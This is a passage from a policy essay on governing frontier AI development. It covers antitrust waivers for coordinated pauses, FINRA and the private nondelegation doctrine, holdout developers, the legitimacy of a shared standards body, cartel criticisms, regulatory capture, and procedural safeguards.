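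The companies take different positions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said it needed no waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, and had been doing so for weeks. Lawfare quotes an earlier request from Anthropic for "clarity on antitrust regulation". By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This asks for much more than permission for certain conversations, and it strengthens the critics' case. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects that a few companies with the same commercial interests should not write the rules. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for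 Antitrust Waiver* reports that some members of Congress also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

Both sides are partly right about whether AI developers need an antitrust exemption, because they are talking about different activities. Former officials such as Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, say legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Their argument is convincing for warnings about software flaws, incident reports and shared tests. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that exchange technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a pause would require.

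The possible protections differ mainly in whom they bind. The agencies could issue new guidance on when they intend to sue. Courts might find it persuasive, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The department reopened the programme for these letters on 8 July and withdrew a letter from 1987 on 5 August (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*), so a developer could not rely on such a letter permanently.

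The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the partners notify the government. It gives similar protection to organisations that write standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies that take part in them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls the Act's protection partial. The firm also suggests that courts would view developers more favourably if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable.

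Congress could exempt agreements to pause, or it could require the pause itself. Felstead considers a legal duty to stop at set thresholds the cleanest solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but thinks it unlikely soon. A duty is also better for enforcement because it would bind developers that never promised to pause, while an exemption would only allow promises that developers might still break. Developers can safely ask for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may jointly petition the government. The legal community has not settled the matter, and in November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing principles were enough.

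### How far a private body can punish

A second legal limit applies when a private body has real power over its members. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private organisation unless a public agency supervises how it uses that power.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, used this doctrine against FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. According to Financial Planning's *Supreme court lets FINRA proceed with Alpine case*, FINRA accuses the firm of stealing more than $54 million from clients and then committing more than 35,000 violations of an order to stop, and Alpine denies the accusations. When FINRA started a fast-track procedure to expel the firm, Alpine asked the courts to block it, arguing that FINRA was either a private body with unlawful power or a government body with improperly appointed officers.

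On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a small part of what it wanted. FINRA could continue its case but could not expel Alpine until the SEC, which supervises FINRA, had reviewed the decision. The court found that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that the doctrine forbids a private body to expel a firm "unilaterally" (quoted in Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024). According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the judges treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because an expelled firm has to close its securities business at once, and winning a review afterwards would not bring the business back.

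The ruling was a preliminary decision on whether Alpine was likely to win, and the two judges in the majority left the larger constitutional questions open, according to Morgan Lewis (2024). That makes it narrower than some summaries suggest. The third judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole proceeding.

Alpine asked the Supreme Court to go further, and the Trump administration sided with FINRA. On 2 June 2025, the court declined to hear the case. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) describes FINRA's structure as intact for now but open to future challenges. Also on 2 June, FINRA proposed rules that would give firms facing certain sanctions more time to seek SEC review, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025).

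In June 2026 another appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over a company owner but raised doubts about trying such cases without a jury. In October a broker penalised by FINRA asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through its own procedure, according to Corso (2026) in *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*.

The doctrine would matter most for an AI oversight body strong enough to be useful. The planned Standards Authority could expel OpenAI without raising the issue, because no law would stop OpenAI from operating. If Congress made membership a condition for selling frontier models, expulsion would shut down much of OpenAI's business, and under the reasoning in *Alpine* a public agency would have to review the expulsion before it took effect. A body like the one Demis Hassabis proposes would face the same issue once a failed test could block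 a release. A court might treat a blocked release more leniently than an expulsion, since the developer could keep selling its older models and win the case later, but nobody has tested that argument.

Prior review can be quick. A private body could send its findings to an official with the power to order an immediate halt, and then argue for a longer one before the agency. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern. Its licensed verifiers report an imminent danger, and the commerce secretary decides how to respond. This arrangement draws on private experts' knowledge while leaving the power to close a business with someone answerable to the public.

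### The developer that never joins

Enforcement measures that depend on membership do not work against a developer that stays outside the agreement. Such a developer can even benefit from the agreement, because it keeps working while the members pause. Alaga and Schuett warn that a single outside developer may be enough to cause severe harm.

Members would run a legal risk if they punished an outsider themselves, for example by refusing to sell it computing power. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two outside firms without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. An AI body that includes Google and Microsoft could face a similar case if its members agreed to deny cloud services to a start-up. An order from a government agency, with a hearing, would be much safer.

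Rewards can persuade some outsiders to join. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Government contracts and cheaper insurance could also attract developers. But the developer that gains most from ignoring safety will be the last to join, so the basic duties have to apply to anyone who trains a frontier model, whether or not they are members.

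The law also has to reach whoever controls the developer. Eric Smith, the founder and majority owner of a brokerage firm, argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it himself. He lost, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). Without a similar rule, an AI law would let a parent company move a forbidden training run to a subsidiary that had not signed any agreement.

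### The member that leaves

A member can also obey until an order becomes too burdensome and then resign, as states have done. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and claimed that its withdrawal took effect the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It had already expelled the inspectors, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

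FINRA's bylaws make it harder for a firm to escape discipline by resigning. FINRA can bring a case for up to two years after a firm leaves, over conduct that began while the firm was a member. A shared AI body could add that a halt already in force continues after a member resigns, and that inspectors keep their access until the halt ends. Both terms would have to be in a court-enforceable contract or a statute, because a former member has no other reason to honour them.

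A deposit that members forfeit if they leave would also help. Leaving is easier to deter than cheating because everyone can see it. With the figures used earlier, if secret violations are caught a quarter of the time, the fine must be 8 to cancel the expected gain from cheating. A member that leaves openly gains only 2 in the first round, so a deposit of 2 would be enough. If the lead could be decisive and T is 50, the deposit would have to be 47. No developer would hand over that much in advance, and the body would then need a judge or a cloud supplier able to stop the departing member's training run.

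## What would make a shared body legitimate

A shared body that can get a court or a cloud supplier to stop a training run can impose its decisions on developers that disagree with them. It also needs the right to do so, which can mean three things. The body has legal authority if a statute, treaty or contract gives it its powers, public acceptance if enough people believe it has the right to decide, and a moral right to rule if that belief is correct. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) say in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that disputes about the WTO's legitimacy are typically about the moral right.

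Suppose Congress let the commerce secretary halt any model without giving reasons. The secretary would have legal authority, and after a frightening accident most voters might approve. But if the secretary halted a company's model because its chief executive had criticised the president, the company could fairly say that the secretary had no right to do so.

An institution with a moral right to rule gives people a reason to obey even decisions they think are wrong. Under such an institution, a developer that thought a failed test was unfair would pause anyway and appeal. Without that reason, it would obey only when it agreed or feared the penalty, and most penalties are too small to deter a frontier developer. Buchanan and Keohane add that an institution can deserve support without being perfectly just, because people disagree about justice and need working institutions to make progress towards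 it.

### Participation, results and fair procedure

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two kinds of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, mainly through elections, and output legitimacy comes from rules that solve people's problems. An elected parliament that passes a useless safety law has only input legitimacy, while an unelected panel of engineers that prevents accidents has only output legitimacy.

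In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how an institution turns what people want into decisions. She asks whether the process works, whether decision-makers answer for their decisions and let the public see how they make them, and whether the process includes the groups concerned and is open to consultation. In her view, good procedure does little to make up for bad results or a lack of participation, but biased or corrupt procedure discredits even good results and broad participation. If a tester secretly gave one developer the test questions, few people would trust its other results, even if it had caught several dangerous models.

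Scharpf concluded that the EU has to rely mainly on results for its legitimacy, because Europeans do not elect an EU government or think of themselves as one people. An international AI body would have no world electorate either, and its results would be hard to judge, since ten years without a disaster could be due to good supervision or luck. The body would therefore have to earn more of its legitimacy through participation and procedure than one that repairs roads.

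### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler tests of legitimacy for global institutions. The first is the consent of states, which proves little when many governments abuse their own citizens. Weak states may also have no real choice, and poor countries accepted the trade rules of the 1986–94 round partly because their alternatives were unattractive. The second test, consent by democratic states alone, is better but leaves out everyone else the rules affect. The third, worldwide democracy, is not currently achievable. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critical paper on their proposal, describes a wider literature in which scholars see a growing gap between the power of international institutions and the justification for it.

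Their own standard combines several conditions:

- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not persistently violate basic human rights.
- It brings benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative is clearly better.
- It follows its own procedures and pursues its declared goals.
- It gives outsiders the information they need to check all this, and lets them challenge its goals.

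The standard does not specify how many democracies must consent or how large the benefits must be. It also depends on outsiders who can use the information. For AI, some of that information, such as test questions and details of weapons, has to stay secret, so a few outside reviewers would need security clearance.

### Three bodies put to the test

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would get its legal authority from contracts with its members. It might produce good results, because its founders know the models well, but it is weak on participation. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays a report that the authority would decide which models need assessment, though the working group had not settled who could join. The group does not expect Meta and many open-model developers to be in the first round, but once their models are capable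 enough, they could face standards they had no part in writing.

The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list of possible scientific advisers, which includes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the federal testing centre. Both know the subject very well, but METR evaluates models for two of the authority's founders and might need the authority's certificate to continue. With so few experts available, the authority cannot avoid every conflict of interest, but it could require advisers to stay out of decisions about their own organisations.

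To be legitimate, the authority would need published membership criteria, seats for rivals and the public, and a government agency that approves its rules and hears appeals. According to 李, the founders' earlier plan for federal oversight stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. If so, Zuckerberg and Huang's opposition helped leave the three companies with less public supervision than those companies had asked for.

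A national agency's decisions can bind foreign users, as the June order against Anthropic did. American voters can punish their government for a bad order, but a Canadian hospital that loses its software cannot. BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* reports that governments outside the United States and China had contacted Cohere, a Canadian developer, because they were worried about their own access. Their worry is reasonable, although Cohere benefits from it because it sells an alternative to American models.

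An agency does not need foreigners' votes to halt a model that could help someone build a weapon, and the halt may protect them too. Its moral claim is weaker if it imposes burdens on them that it would not impose on its own citizens for the same risk. To meet that standard, it would have to take harm abroad into account, give affected governments its reasons, and let foreign customers object. Outside emergencies, it should also give notice. For example, if the danger is a model's hacking ability, a foreign hospital could keep a restricted version for 30 days while it found a replacement.

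An international body run by the United States and China, such as the council in MIRI's proposed treaty, might be effective, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. But about four-fifths of the world's people live elsewhere, and only one of the two governments is democratic. The two governments could also excuse each other's violations.

To be legitimate, a council founded by the United States and China would have to admit other countries, let a technical panel publish its findings without either founder's approval, and ask members to reaffirm the treaty every few years. The two founders might refuse to let other members outvote them on their own security. One compromise might let them negotiate inspections of their most secret sites with each other, while a wider assembly approves the budget, new members and any sanctions against other countries.

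### The charge that large developers are building a cartel

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, published the best-known attack on the leading developers on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing the rules and setting the pace of progress for everyone, which he calls a cartel. Two days later he said that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

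Gomez's main precedent is credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC gave three rating agencies an official status without publishing how others could earn it. The agencies earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Over the next 25 years the SEC recognised four more agencies, but mergers brought the number back to three. Those three went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

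The example has two faults, a closed list and payment by the companies being assessed. Opening the list would not change who pays. In a 2011 study, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that the quality of corporate bond ratings at the two largest agencies fell as the third, Fitch, gained market share. More competition for the same clients can make ratings more lenient. Gomez is right that a shared body should publish how to join, but open membership alone will not make it strict.

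He also cites the exemption from competition law that European carmakers won in 1985. They argued that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them. AI developers' request for a waiver also uses safety to justify limits on competition. In 2002 the European Commission changed the rules to give independent garages better access to spare parts and technical information.

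Start-ups worry mostly about cost. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 40% for one with $50 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford this. It also alleges financial and family ties between Anthropic and its evaluators, which a public register of interests would make easier to check.

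Developers of open models have an additional concern, because a rule requiring them to be able to recall a model would in effect forbid them to publish its weights. In July companies signed an open letter defending open models, and Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst wrote that users should control the technology to avoid "tech oligarchy control", quoted in BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. The Logic's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley’s defence of open AI models* counted 77 signatories, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. Two of the Standards Authority's three founders therefore publicly support open models, though signing a letter requires little of them.

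Other critics want binding public rules. Senator Bernie Sanders called for international safety rules in place of voluntary industry standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU asked for international oversight, Stan reports. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) would let the companies' plan go ahead if governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. It would also extend the standards to competition, for example by covering smaller developers' access to computing power. (Google and Meta donate to Brookings.)

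David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks the leading labs want government intervention to protect them from competition, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Industry can influence public rules. Chatham House reports that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, and that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models.

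### How good are the replies?

Developers' expertise, which supporters of an industry body cite in its defense, is a reason to let developers help design tests, but not to let them decide how much danger the public should accept.

An industry body can act sooner than Congress, which is a strong argument for interim tests but does little to justify giving the founders permanent control. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) defend private standards as the most promising "second-best" approach when ideal governance is unattainable, but they are referring to voluntary standards developed through an open process with many kinds of participants. A body that three companies design among themselves does not yet meet that condition.

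Demis Hassabis's proposed exemption for less capable models addresses much of the complaint about cost. It does not help a start-up whose product depends on an open frontier model that the body has blocked, or a growing company that crosses the threshold after its larger rivals have written the rules. Such companies should have a vote before they reach the threshold. Not everyone outside the group has been shut out, however. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

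Hassabis's independent board majority may not be enough if it is a bare one. Suppose a board has nine seats, developers fill four of them and vote together, and each of the five independent members has a 20% chance of siding with them on a given vote. The developers then have a 67% chance of getting the one extra vote they need. If they fill only two seats, they need three of the seven independent members, and their chance falls to 15%. These odds also depend on who nominates the independent members and where those members hope to work next.

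### How dealers captured a self-regulator

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became part of FINRA in 2007, is an example of capture. It regulated brokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers profited from the spread, the gap between the prices at which they bought and sold a share.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths, such as one-eighth or three-eighths. That kept the spread at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents, so an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares paid an extra $125.

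The SEC reported in 1996 that the dealers had too much influence over the association, which had not investigated them properly. The association had also pursued small firms that used an automated system to trade against those dealers, and had made it harder for some of these firms to join. A regulator run by large firms was lenient with them and strict with their rivals, which is close to what Gomez fears. The association agreed to separate regulation from running the market, give the public more seats on its board and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

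The SEC had supervised the association throughout, so a public supervisor doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice capture quickly. Two academics found the pattern in trading data available to outsiders. An AI body should publish how it treats each applicant, how long each decision takes and how often each developer fails, so that outsiders can look for patterns.

### When the power to halt serves politics

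A government that wants to silence a critic or help a friend could misuse a body that can halt every developer. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan would leave Washington's export-control powers in place, so a determined administration could bypass the new body. Legislation would have to prevent that as well as set up a better process.

A licensing process can burden a company that has angered the government, even if the company keeps its licences. In September 1972, during the Watergate investigation, President Nixon privately predicted that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television licences. A few months later, groups that included some of his associates challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both licences, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that defending them took two and a half years and cost more than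 a million dollars.

Those licences came up for renewal every three years. A developer that releases a model every three months would need permission 12 times in that time, so officials would have many more chances to apply pressure. They could do so without refusing any model. If they approved a favoured company's models in 10 days and a rival's in 60, the favoured company would gain 50 days with each release. Legal deadlines and published waiting times would expose this favouritism. Test scorers could also work without knowing whose model it is, although with so few developers they might guess.

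### What each safeguard costs in time

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies for standards, verification and halts | One body bends the standard to get the verdict it wants | Weeks for standards; hours for a halt if duty officers are always available |
| Published reasons | Officials act from favouritism or politics | About a day for a summary; longer to remove secrets from a full account |
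| Appeal | A decision is wrong or unfair | None if the halt stays in force meanwhile; weeks if it doesn't |
| Fixed terms | A government or founder dismisses members who displease it | Little, but an incompetent member is slow to remove |
| Rotation of evaluators | Evaluators grow too close to a developer | Weeks for each newcomer to learn the developer's systems |
| Sunset clause, which ends a power unless legislators renew it | Powers outlast their purpose | None day to day, but a power could lapse during a crisis |
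| Independent review | Insiders repeat a mistake without noticing | None if reviewers start after the decision |

The order in which the body applies these safeguards matters more than their number. If each quarterly revision of the tests needed 30 days of public comment, 14 days of independent review and 30 days for appeals, one after another, the process would take 74 of roughly 91 days. The body could instead use a new test provisionally while reviewers examine it. For halts, an official can act first and give a short reason the same day, and the developer can appeal while its model stays off.

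Separating the three powers gives no protection if one person appoints the heads of all three bodies. Staggered terms limit how many members one person can appoint. If a board has nine members with nine-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year, a president fills only four seats in a four-year term. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not protect the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. Fixed terms in a federal statute may therefore protect members from dismissal less than they appear to.

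Appeals are also biased against halts. A developer will appeal against a halt, but usually nobody appeals against a decision not to halt, because the people at risk don't know about it or can't afford a lawyer. Officials whose decisions are overturned only for excessive caution may become less cautious. A public advocate with access to the evidence could challenge decisions to let work continue. These challenges would need short deadlines, or opponents could use them to delay every release.

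### Who speaks for people without a seat

Countries that use frontier models but do not build them have the least influence over these bodies. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's plan gives neither South Africa nor any other African government a say in which models reach its market. A seat might not be enough, because a government that fears losing access to AI will hesitate to vote against its supplier. Chatham House says many developing countries put access to AI ahead of regulating it because they depend on American or Chinese technology.

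Giving each country one vote can be unfair when some have much more at stake than others. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses the theory that equal votes are fair only when people have roughly equal stakes in a decision. A halt might cost the United States billions of dollars and a small island state almost nothing. Lefkowitz notes that states can at least choose whether to enter an international agreement. That freedom is worth less with AI, because a country that refuses to sign a treaty could still suffer an epidemic that a foreign model helped to start.

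The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, shows one way to balance unequal stakes. Its board has ten votes for donors, companies and foundations, and ten for developing countries, charities and people living with the diseases. Important decisions that go to a vote need a two-thirds majority in each group, so four members of either group can block a decision. An AI body could divide its votes between countries with frontier developers and countries without them, and require both groups to approve standards and budgets. The body should not use this rule for emergency halts, because four reluctant members could keep a dangerous model running.

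Countries outside such a body still have some leverage as customers of AI developers. The Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* points out that public procurement is worth roughly 13% of GDP in OECD countries and that contracts can require safety tests before use. A small country has little bargaining power alone, but 20 countries using the same contract terms would be harder to ignore. They could also ask for notice before a supplier withdraws a model, although a supplier can't promise to disobey its own government.

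Governments do not speak for everyone in their countries, and some would use a seat mainly to get more chips. The public advocate should therefore take complaints directly from people and companies harmed by a model, in any country, and have the money to investigate those complaints. Developers could fund the office through a fee set by law, as long as neither they nor the board could cut its budget after an unwelcome case.
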